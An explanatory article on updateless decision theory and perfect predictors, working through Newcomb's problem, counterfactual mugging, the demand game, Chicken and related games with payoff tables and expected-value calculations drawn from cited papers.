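# Updateless decision theory and perfect predictors in two-player games

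## Perfect predictors, best replies and the demand game

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the complete plan of action that looks best by its prior beliefs, the ones it held before it observed anything, and keeps to that plan whatever it observes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces the theory to a post that Wei Dai published on the discussion forum LessWrong in August 2009. Many of the problems that interest its supporters involve someone who predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction, which changes what the agent stands to gain.

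The forecaster may be a second player with goals of its own, in which case one player knows the other's move in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with that knowledge wins every round. In other games the knowledge can hurt the player who has it, and whether it hurts a UDT player has long been disputed. Following the dispute requires some elementary game theory, Newcomb's problem, and the demand game, in which two players each write down a number.

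### Payoffs and best replies

Game theorists describe a game by listing the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants the outcome, all things considered, so a player who can get a payoff of 4 has no reason to accept 3.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the driver whose actions label the rows.

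| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Dare | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player's best reply is the action with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In Chicken, the best reply to a driver who swerves is to dare, which yields 4 instead of 3, and the best reply to a driver who dares is to swerve, which yields 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the other's, so neither would gain by changing alone. Chicken has two equilibria in which the drivers don't randomize, and in each of them one driver dares and the other swerves. Both swerving and both daring are not equilibria, because either driver would gain by switching alone.

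In another equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin to choose between swerving and daring. If the other driver swerves with probability ½, swerving yields ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 on average and daring yields ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, so neither action is better. The drivers crash one time in four, and each averages less than the 3 each would get if both swerved.

The payoffs in the table favor neither driver. Each prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. A driver who is certain that the other will dare can do no better than swerve and get 1. This is why forecasts matter so much in Chicken. They also complicate the idea of equilibrium, because the test for a best reply varies one player's action while holding the other's fixed. If one driver acts on an accurate forecast of the other's choice, it is no longer obvious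 that the first driver's action would stay fixed when the other's choice varies.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle about a foreseen choice, only one player has anything to gain. The philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on LessWrong did much to start the discussion that led to UDT, retells it in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). A superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of a person and leaves. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only box B. Omega put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the person would take only box B, and its predictions were right on all 100 earlier occasions.

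Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as the academic standard and explain how to apply it with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent finds the point that stands for its action, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets the action to the option under consideration, and follows the consequences forward. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the choice to the contents of box B, which Omega settled before it left. Let p be the probability that the million is there. Taking box B alone is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both.

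People who take one box start from the possible outcomes. If Omega is never wrong, a person who takes both boxes finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000, while a person who takes only box B leaves with $1,000,000. The other two outcomes, $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when B is full and nothing for taking B alone when it is empty, require Omega to make a mistake. The causal calculation still gives them weight because it treats p as fixed whichever option the agent considers.

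Both sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem agree that people who take one box end up richer. David Lewis, who favored taking both boxes, held that this proves nothing about rationality, since Omega reserves its riches for people it expects to choose irrationally. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky argues instead that one should first look at which agents get the money and then work out how to do the same systematically. UDT belongs to this second tradition, and a UDT agent takes one box in the standard version of the problem.

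The puzzle arises even if Omega is imperfect. Suppose it is right with probability a, whichever choice the person makes. One-boxers then average a × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average (1 − a) × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. The two amounts are equal at a = 0.5005, and one-boxers average more at any higher accuracy. Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that such problems need a perfect predictor, and give the example of programmers who can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether a program they wrote will cooperate with them. Assuming a perfect predictor mostly makes the arithmetic easier, because there are no mistaken predictions to average over.

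### What a perfect predictor can be

A perfect predictor is a player who always predicts the other player's choice correctly. The definition doesn't specify how the player does this, and writers on the subject have had quite different methods in mind.

The simplest way to predict a player is to run a copy of it. If the player is a computer program that uses no outside source of randomness, running it on the same input always gives the same output, so the prediction is correct as long as the predictor has enough computing power to finish the run. Two players cannot both use this method on each other, because if each runs the other in full, every run contains another run and neither player ever finishes.

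A predictor may also read the program's source code and reason about it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a blackmailer who is a perfect predictor in this sense, a researcher who can tell from an artificial agent's code what the agent will do. This can be much quicker than running the program. For example, one can tell that a one-line program prints the number 5 just by reading it. But no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will output, or whether it will ever output anything, so a predictor that relies on reading code can be perfect only for some range of programs.

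Proof is a stricter form of the same idea. The predictor searches for a proof of a statement such as "this program outputs 5", using the axioms of arithmetic or a similar system. If the axioms are true, everything proved from them is also true, so a forecast based on a proof is never wrong. But the predictor may fail to produce a forecast, either because it runs out of time or because the statement has no proof in the chosen system.

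Often a puzzle's author stipulates that the forecast is right without saying how it is made. Omega, for example, has been right 100 times out of 100 by an unexplained method. This omission causes confusion in some puzzles but not others, because a forecast can be accurate without depending on the choice it forecasts. Someone who always announces "5" will be right every time about a player who always writes 5, but would still have announced "5" if the player had written 6. A predictor who runs a copy of the player would have announced "6". This difference matters to a player deciding what to write, even if the two forecasters have identical records.

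### How an earlier forecast can depend on a later choice

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* uses two pocket calculators to show how a forecast could depend on a later choice without causation running backwards in time. One calculator is on Mars and the other is on Venus, and both are set to compute 123 × 456. Someone who learns that the Mars display reads 56,088 can conclude at once that the Venus display reads the same, before light could have travelled between the planets. No signal passes between the calculators, and their displays match because both follow from the same fact of arithmetic. Even someone who already knows the calculators' complete physical state can learn about one display from the other, so long as they have not yet worked out the product.

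A predictor who runs a copy of the agent is like one of the calculators. The copy ran yesterday and the agent chooses today, but both carry out the same computation, so their outputs cannot differ. Decision theorists call this relation logical dependence, meaning that one output follows from the other by logic and neither has to cause the other. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of its computation wherever and whenever that computation runs. He called this timeless decision theory, which is closely related to UDT.

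The calculator example also applies to imperfect prediction. Yudkowsky imagines three calculators with slightly noisy circuits, two showing 56,088 and one showing 56,086. An observer would treat the displays as unreliable readings of the same product, and would still learn something about each from the others. Similarly, the agent's choice and the prediction of someone who is right 90 percent of the time can both be unreliable results of the same computation, so that each is evidence about the other.

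Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical programs that play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player receives 0. An agent that follows CDT assigns a fixed probability p to the other program cooperating. It values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it defects. But because the programs are identical, they must act alike, and the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each. A program that takes this into account cooperates for entirely selfish reasons.

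The weak point of this idea is the meaning of "if the program had chosen otherwise". A program without randomness produces exactly one output on a given input, so supposing that it produced another is mathematically false, like supposing that 123 × 456 is 56,089. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critical review of a later theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, Wolfgang Schwarz complains that they never explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. He also asks why an agent should not suppose instead that it is the kind of agent who chooses the other option, which could at least have been true. Soares and Fallenstein themselves grant that nobody has a satisfactory general account of such suppositions.

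The difficulty matters little in practice when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, since the copy's output is the forecast. It becomes serious when the predictor has only a rough knowledge of how the agent makes decisions, because it is then much less clear which of the predictor's conclusions would have been different if the agent had chosen differently.

### The demand game

In the demand game, unlike in Newcomb's problem, predictors have a stake in the outcome. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's number. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. If the sum is higher, both receive nothing. In Soares and Fallenstein's two sample plays, players who write 4 and 3 receive $4 and $3, and players who both write 6 receive nothing.

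There are 121 ways to play the game, and 66 of them pay out. Against an opponent who writes some number k from 0 to 9, the best reply is 10 − k, because a lower number earns less and a higher number earns nothing. Against an opponent who writes 10, every number earns nothing, so every number is a best reply. Every pair of numbers that sums to exactly 10 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and there are eleven such pairs, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0. The pair in which both players write 10 is a twelfth equilibrium, in which both earn nothing.

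The demand game resembles Chicken if the players may write only 4 or 6. The best reply to 6 is 4 and the best reply to 4 is 6, so writing 6 corresponds to daring, and two 6s correspond to the crash. The match is not exact, because a player who writes 4 gets $4 whatever the other does, whereas a driver who swerves is better off if the other driver swerves too. But in both games each player wants to be the one who dares, and equilibrium alone does not determine who that will be. An even split is no more stable than 6 and 4 by the test of best replies, even though it looks like the obvious compromise.

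Economists had long studied games with these rules as the Nash demand game. For the version with a predictor, Soares and Fallenstein credit "Slepnev (2011)", which their reference list identifies as a LessWrong post by Vladimir Slepnev dated 19 May 2011. But that post is about a variant of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before it chooses. Unlike the demand game, that problem doesn't involve writing down numbers.

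The game appeared half a year earlier, in the comments under a post by cousin_it (2010), *Another attempt to explain UDT*. When asked which problems in decision theory remained open, cousin_it listed five and called the third "the stupid winner paradox". Two superintelligences who play a demand game for $10 can presumably settle on $5 each, but a human facing a superintelligence can demand $9 and count on the opponent to foresee it. Another commenter asked whether this was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. cousin_it said no and explained that both players write down a sum, and both get nothing if the total is over $10. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists cousin_it as the author of the 2011 post too, so Soares and Fallenstein cited the wrong post by the right person.

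Still, the commenter's question was reasonable, because a player who can perfectly foresee the other's number is in much the same position as someone who has been shown it, even though both players write their numbers at the same time. Thirteen years later, Wei Dai returned to the thread and wrote that the stupid winner paradox was "definitely" still an open problem.

The paradox raises the question of what number a UDT player writes when the opponent can foresee it, and what number it writes when it can foresee the opponent's. Another question is whether choosing a policy in advance would have the same effect as a visible commitment. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has won if the other driver can still swerve. The human who demands $9 cannot simulate the superintelligence, so the demand is safe only if a general idea of how the superintelligence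 reasons is enough to tell what it will write.

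## How updateless decision theory chooses

Dai designed the first version of UDT as a computer program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks readers to imagine being an artificial agent's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and an input, X, which is a string of bits that records the agent's memories and everything it has sensed. It must return an output, Y, which is its decision. "Run S" doesn't explain how to choose Y, because Dai is asking what S should be.

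Dai starts by considering what would happen if S returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S with input X would get Y back and continue from there, so someone who knows that program can work out how Y would affect the rest of its run. The output also affects programs that never call S but contain something logically equivalent to it, such as a differently written program that always gives the same answers. This relation is called logical dependence, and it also holds between the two pocket calculators.

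The physical world then counts as one more program, which runs S wherever the agent, or a predictor's copy of the agent, makes the decision. The agent may not know which program describes its world, so Dai gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function that rates the ways in which they might run. The agent then chooses as follows:

1. It takes the input X and considers each possible output Y in turn.
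2. For each Y, it estimates how probable each history of the world-programs would be if S returned Y on input X.
3. It multiplies the probability of each history by its utility and adds up the results.
4. It returns the output with the highest total.

The estimates come from a subroutine that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", which assigns probabilities to mathematical facts that the agent cannot work out with certainty. Dai assumed that the agent has one and left open the problem of how it works.

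In Newcomb's problem, the world-program calls S twice, once when Omega makes its prediction and once when the agent stands in front of the boxes. Both calls must return the same output, so histories in which Omega makes a mistake get no weight, and "one box" has the higher expected utility.

None of the four steps is a Bayesian update. An agent that updates on X discards every world in which it would not have observed X and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent keeps every program on its list at the original weight. Many of these programs make no difference to the choice because nothing in them depends on what S outputs on X. But a program that contains a prediction of S's output on X still matters, even if the agent's observations show that the agent is not in that program's world.

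An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, despite the name, and Dai included an example to show this. An urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that comes up. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those that remain, which is ½ at the start, 4/9 after one red and 3/8 after two reds, as a Bayesian would calculate. The agent responds to the draws because a good policy assigns different predictions to different observations.

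### Two numbered copies

Under the 2009 rule, the agent picks an output for the one input it has received and leaves open what it would do on other inputs. In February 2010, Dai gave an example in which this goes wrong. Omega copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

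The copy with the number 1 has to estimate what its choice implies about the other copy's choice. If it concludes that the other will choose the same, A and B both lead to nothing. If it concludes that the other will choose the opposite, both lead to $10, so it might as well choose A. But the copy with the number 2 runs the same code and reasons the same way, so it also chooses A, and neither gets anything.

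The 2009 rule can still succeed if the agent is given a suitable mathematical intuition. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 assumes that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both get paid. But then the solution comes from whoever wrote the intuition, and the rule contributes very little.

Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, has the agent set its input aside and first compare complete policies. There are four in the example:

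| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and choose, say, A for input 1 and B for input 2. Each copy then takes the action that the policy assigns to its own input.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally. In UDT 1.1, the expected utility of a policy is

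EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every possible E.

A policy f is a function that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. E is one way all the world-programs might run, with an execution history for each program. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(f, E) is the probability it assigns to E if the agent follows f. For any one policy, these probabilities add up to 1. U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility, f\*, and returns f\*(X) when input X arrives. In the 2009 version, M depends on a single input and output instead of a whole policy. Because X doesn't appear in the corrected formula, the agent can do the calculation once, before it observes anything.

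The number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible observations. A player in the demand game who sees nothing before writing a number has eleven policies, one for each number. A player who first learns the opponent's number can respond to each of the eleven possibilities in eleven ways, which makes 11¹¹ policies, or about 285 billion.

The correction works in Dai's example because the copies share their code and their goals, so each can compute the same policy for both. Players with different code and opposed interests share no such policy. Dai suspected that reasoning about logical dependence might never be enough to produce a fair result between such players, because it had not been enough even for two copies of one agent.

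### Counterfactual mugging

The standard illustration of not updating comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, known to be honest, tells a person that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. It says it would have paid the person $10,000 if the coin had come up heads, but only if it had predicted that they would hand over the $100 after tails. Nesov rules out the obvious practical reasons for paying by stipulating that the person will never meet Omega again and that there is no parallel world in which the coin came up heads.

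| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average before the toss | Value once tails is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates decides by the last column. It has learned that the coin came up tails, so it gives heads a probability of zero, and the $10,000 no longer affects its calculation. It is left to choose between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay.

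A UDT agent pays. It compares policies by their expected value before the toss, and paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 more than refusing. When it learns that the coin came up tails, it uses that only to look up the action the best policy assigns to tails. As cousin_it explained in 2010, the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and the agent still gives them equal weight after learning which one it is in.

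Dai wrote the same problem as a short program, with heads and tails swapped and the agent starting with $100. Paying then leaves the agent with an average of $5,050 and refusing leaves it with $100, again a difference of $4,950. The agent must also examine Omega's prediction routine and judge how reliable it is. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q whatever the agent's policy, paying gains an average of q × $5,000 − $50 and refusing gains an average of (1 − q) × $5,000. Paying is better whenever q is above 0.505, so a UDT agent that values money in proportion to its amount will pay even a rather poor predictor.

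### Policy selection and logical dependence

UDT combines two ideas that appeared together in Dai's post but don't depend on each other. The first is policy selection, or choosing a whole policy using one's prior beliefs. The second is accounting for logical dependence when working out what would follow from a choice.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separated the two using causal graphs with separate nodes for an agent's policy and its action. They tested various combinations on Newcomb's problem, a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical source code, and a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In that version, the agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses, and the predictor puts the million there if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box on seeing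 it.

| Policy selection | Logical dependence | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Yes | No | One box | One box | Defect |
| No | Yes | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Yes | Yes | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent with neither idea follows ordinary causal decision theory. Adding only policy selection gives an updateless causal agent, which chooses the policy with the best causal effects. This agent does well in both versions of Newcomb's problem because its policy, which the predictor examined, is a cause of the prediction. It still defects against its twin, because neither agent's policy causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a blackmailer who works from an old copy of the agent's code.

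An agent that relies on logical dependence alone cooperates with its twin because it treats their two outputs as one. But if it can see the million, it treats the contents of the box as fixed and takes both boxes. A predictor who expects this will usually have left the box empty. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that, with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, such an agent averages $11,000, while an agent bound to take only one box whenever it sees the million averages $990,010. The agent that relies on logical dependence alone would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging once it knew the coin had come up tails.

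The agent must compare whole policies and also leave its observations out of the evaluation. If it judges policies by its updated beliefs after tails, the policy of paying scores −$100 and the policy of refusing scores $0, the same as the individual acts. Because comparing policies is not enough on its own, MacDermott and colleagues prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

They also point out that updating makes no difference when the players have nothing to observe. In the plain demand game, each player's policy is a single number. If the opponent foresees a UDT player's number, the UDT player needs logical dependence, or at least a causal link from its policy to the forecast, to take the opponent's reply into account. Policy selection matters when the UDT player learns something, such as the opponent's number, before it writes its own.

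Philosophers had arrived at policy selection before Dai. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing by overall policy. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) described a "cohesive" decision theory, in which an agent performs the act it would have wanted to bind itself to at the start, judged by its initial beliefs and utilities. Neither proposal included Dai's treatment of the agent as an algorithm that may run in several places. The theory closest to UDT is functional decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state its principle that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and pick the output with the best results. Like UDT, it combines the two ideas, and it corresponds to the last row of the table.

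### What the rule leaves open

EU(f) has a definite value only once M and U are specified. Much of the disagreement about what UDT does in games arises because people specify M differently.

M has to contain a prior, the probabilities that the agent gives to different worlds before it observes anything. In counterfactual mugging the fair coin determines most of the prior, but few situations specify the odds. Meacham considered several candidates. An agent could use the first beliefs it had, but it seems arbitrary to favor those over, for example, its last ones. It could use the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence, which Meacham found more attractive, although philosophers disagree about whether there is only one such set of beliefs. Or it could use the initial beliefs of an ideal reasoner in its situation.

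It can also matter when the agent's policy is assumed to start. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor in Newcomb's problem who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. A causal agent that picks its policy after its birth will take both boxes, because its policy can no longer affect what the predictor reads. An agent that recognizes logical dependence can avoid this particular problem if the predictor in effect computes the agent's decision function. It still needs to know which facts its prior already includes, and some of these may be mathematical, such as what an opponent's program will output.

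A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega, to show how much the choice depends on the prior. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise face Omega's coin toss. A policy of paying Omega earns (1 − p) × $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing earns p × $10,000, so refusing is better once p exceeds about 0.33. A UDT agent still takes No-mega into account after meeting Omega, because the agent's policy determines what No-mega would have paid. Another commenter replied that a third being, who rewards people for paying, is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel out. That may well be reasonable, but it relies on a judgment about the prior that is not part of the theory.

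M must also specify how the world would go if the agent followed f, including when f is a policy the agent will not follow. In that case the supposition is mathematically false, and Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic it breaks and how the break affects other programs. If the agent is certain what it will do, ordinary conditional probability cannot handle the alternatives, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. Finding the copies of the agent is also hard, since the same algorithm may be written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code.

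MacDermott and colleagues also note that, while an experimenter can learn the causal effects of a policy by randomly assigning policies to similar agents and recording how they do, nobody knows of an experiment that would show how the world would be if an algorithm had a different output. They suggest that an updateless version of evidential decision theory, in which the agent treats its own policy as evidence about the world, may be good enough for most purposes, since ordinary observation can supply the probabilities it needs. Other researchers have replaced the mathematical intuition with a search for proofs, which makes the rule precise but creates new problems.

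In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists how to define these suppositions among several open problems and is unsure whether UDT is on the right track.

### The case against not updating

The main objection to UDT is that it has agents act on probabilities they know to be out of date. The person in Nesov's problem knows that the coin came up tails, so handing over $100 will benefit no one in the actual world. Nesov says that paying looks absurd from that position.

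Meacham considers the objection that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current beliefs, and thinks it is hard to turn into an argument. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current beliefs, the objector has assumed that UDT and its relatives are wrong. If the objector wants a reason to accept such a theory, Meacham answers that we should judge it by its verdicts over a range of cases, and that agents who follow it avoid some disasters that standard theories lead to. This answer shifts the burden of proof, but it will not persuade someone who finds the verdict on counterfactual mugging plainly wrong.

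Supporters of UDT usually appeal to what the agent would have wanted earlier. Before the toss, even an agent that updates would choose to sign a contract to pay, and MacDermott and colleagues observe that an agent who acts as it would have committed itself to act gets the same results without the contract. This argument is strongest in a symmetric version of the problem. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and it then pays $10,000 if the person would also have paid after the other result. People who pay always finish $9,900 ahead, while people who refuse gain nothing. An agent that updates also refuses here, since after either result it regards the $10,000 as already settled. The symmetric case does not change the fact that, in Nesov's original problem, a person who pays after tails ends up $100 poorer than one who refuses.

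Some philosophers and computer scientists think that an agent can get the benefits of UDT while still updating. If Omega predicts people by simulating them, a person who seems to be facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem may be in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a causal agent who thinks this 50 percent likely, and who cares about the money its real counterpart receives, should value taking one box $499,500 more than taking both. A similar argument favors paying in counterfactual mugging, because the person who hears "tails" may be the simulated one, whose answer decides whether the real one gets $10,000. But Cooper and colleagues also show that this approach can fail when a small change in the agent's probability of choosing an act can cause a sudden jump in how others behave. In some such cases, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation will make the causal agent's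 choice agree with the best policy.

Dai's 2023 post attributes the disagreement partly to values. Most people seem to care especially about what happens to them, here and now. UDT's utility function is defined over the histories of whole worlds, so it cannot express this preference. If the person in Nesov's problem cares only about the world in which the coin came up tails, refusing to pay is not obviously a mistake, even though the day before they would have wanted to promise to pay. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a description that acknowledges this conflict, in which paying is cooperating with one's past self.

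Soto (2024) makes a more practical criticism in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Soto agrees that not updating is exactly right for an agent that only wants the highest expected value by its prior. But the prior may be badly wrong about a complicated world, and an agent that always judges policies by that prior can keep acting on the mistake. Soto also expects updateless agents to coordinate less well with one another. In the demand game, for instance, two players might each start out believing that the other will probably give way, and each adopt the policy of writing 6 whatever they learn about the other. Both would then get nothing, even if each discovered the other's policy.

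## When the opponent predicts the UDT player

Suppose the opponent predicts the UDT player's policy and makes its best reply, and the UDT player knows this. The UDT player then chooses the policy that gives it the highest utility, given the opponent's best reply to that policy. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, express this as the condition that, for each policy the agent considers, the agent is certain that the predictor will make the best reply to that policy. In the formula for UDT 1.1, a single history then has probability 1 for each policy f, so EU(f) is the utility of that history.

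### Writing 9 in the demand game

The best reply to a number n from 0 to 9 is still 10 − n, so a UDT player who writes n gets n dollars. The table shows some of the eleven policies.

| UDT player writes | Predictor's best reply | UDT player gets | Predictor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0 | $10 |
| 1 | 9 | $1 | $9 |
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 8 | 2 | $8 | $2 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | any number | $10 or $0 | $0 |

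In the last row, the UDT player writes 10 and the predictor gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no financial reason to write 0 rather than any other number. If the predictor writes 0 with probability z, writing 10 earns the UDT player 10z dollars on average, which is more than the $9 from writing 9 only if z is above 0.9. If the predictor picked one of the eleven numbers at random, writing 10 would earn the UDT player about 91 cents on average.

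So the UDT player writes 9, unless it has good reason to expect that an indifferent predictor will almost always choose in its favor. The dollar it gives up gives the predictor an incentive to write 1. If the players could write amounts in cents, the UDT player would demand $9.99.

A player that follows causal decision theory (CDT) treats the predictor's number as fixed, so it could end up writing almost any number against the same opponent. If it is sure that the predictor will write 5, it writes 5. The predictor foresees this and writes 5, so the player's belief is correct. If it is instead sure that the predictor will write 9, it writes 1, and its belief is again correct. The same can happen with any pair of numbers that sums to 10, and CDT alone gives no reason to expect one pair rather than another. The UDT player treats the predictor's reply as depending on its own number, so it can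 compare the pairs and pick the one it likes best, apart from the unreliable pair of 10 and 0.

### Where predictability helps and where it hurts

Chicken is similar. Daring makes the predictor swerve and earns the UDT player 4, while swerving makes the predictor dare and earns the UDT player 1. So the UDT player dares, and the predictor gets 1.

Whether foresight leaves the predictor worse off depends on what the drivers would have done without it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyzed games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and so learn its action. If a subsidy makes simulation always worthwhile, two of the three equilibria in Chicken disappear: the one that favors the simulating player and the one in which both drivers randomize. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the simulating player would have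 received 4 in the first and an average of 2 in the second.

A UDT player may even choose an action that is worse than another action no matter what the predictor does. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example called the commitment game. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the UDT player's payoff.

| | Predictor plays Up | Predictor plays Down |
|---|---|---|
| UDT player plays Left | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
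| UDT player plays Right | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left gives the UDT player 1 more than Right whatever the predictor does, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem pays $1,000 more whatever box B contains. But the predictor's best reply to Left is Down, which gives the UDT player 1, and its best reply to Right is Up, which gives the UDT player 2. The UDT player therefore plays Right. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because the UDT player would gain by switching to Left if the predictor's action stayed fixed. Without prediction, the players would play Left and Down, so prediction leaves the predictor 1 worse off and the UDT player 1 better off.

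In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the UDT player still defects against a predictor that gives its best reply. The predictor's best reply to either action is to defect, so the UDT player gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Cooperating is better for the UDT player only if the predictor copies the action it foresees. The UDT player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

A predictor that mirrors a cooperating UDT player is not making its best reply, since it could get 3 by defecting. A twin that runs the UDT player's own program also matches its move, but without deciding to copy it.

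The order of moves matters too. If the predictor moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the UDT player sees the move before acting, the UDT player can adopt the policy of copying it. A predictor that foresees this gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so its best reply is to cooperate, and the UDT player then cooperates as well. An agent that updates would defect after seeing the predictor cooperate, so a predictor that foresees this would defect.

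Predictability often does the UDT player no harm because the player can secure its payoff from any pure-strategy equilibrium by playing its part in that equilibrium, provided the predictor has only one best reply. It may also do better, as in the commitment game. Predictability hurts when the player needs the opponent not to know what it will do.

Matching pennies is the simplest case. Each player shows heads or tails, and the predictor wins a dollar from the UDT player if the sides match and pays it a dollar if they differ. A perfect predictor always matches, so the UDT player loses a dollar whichever side it shows. Scott Garrabrant described a similar game in a comment on a post by cousin_it (2014), *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*. Omega simulates a deterministic program to predict which of two boxes it will pick, then puts a dollar in the other box. The program can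 never get the dollar unless it has an outside source of randomness.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that in any zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, being able to simulate the opponent never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff. In one of their examples, one player hides a number from 1 to N and the other tries to guess it. The guesser wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. With N = 10, a hider who picks at random gains 0.8 on average against a guesser who can't predict the choice, but loses 1 every time against a perfect predictor.

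Predictability can also harm both players. In another of their examples, one person proposes a joint business that would be worth 100 to each partner. The person who accepts must then protect their savings with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess sends the thief to jail, so an ordinary proposer would not try to steal the money. A proposer who can predict the password will steal it, leaving the victim with −10. A UDT player who receives the proposal finds that every password leads to theft and declines, so both players miss out on the 100.

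### Tossing a coin

A player who loses at matching pennies by being predictable might try choosing at random, but whether this helps depends on how much the predictor foresees. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, compare predictors that learn only the probability of each action with predictors that also learn the random outcome. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a predictor that knows only these probabilities gains no advantage, but one that also foresees the robot's random numbers wins every round.

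In matching pennies, a UDT player facing a predictor that knows only its odds should show heads half the time, and it will then break even on average. If it shows heads with any other probability h, the predictor shows the more likely side and gains |2h − 1| dollars on average. If the predictor also predicts which side the player will show, the player loses a dollar whatever odds it chooses.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses an old problem, Death in Damascus, to show the limits of randomizing with a coin that the predictor can foresee. Death tells a traveler in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The traveler may stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and values survival at $1,000. Death is a perfect predictor and has already written one of the two cities in an appointment book. A CDT traveler who expects to be in one city would rather be in the other. On one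 account of CDT, the traveler settles this by tossing a mental coin that favors staying with probability 0.5005. But Death knows how the coin will land, so the traveler dies in either city. A UDT traveler sees that both options end in death and stays to save the dollar.

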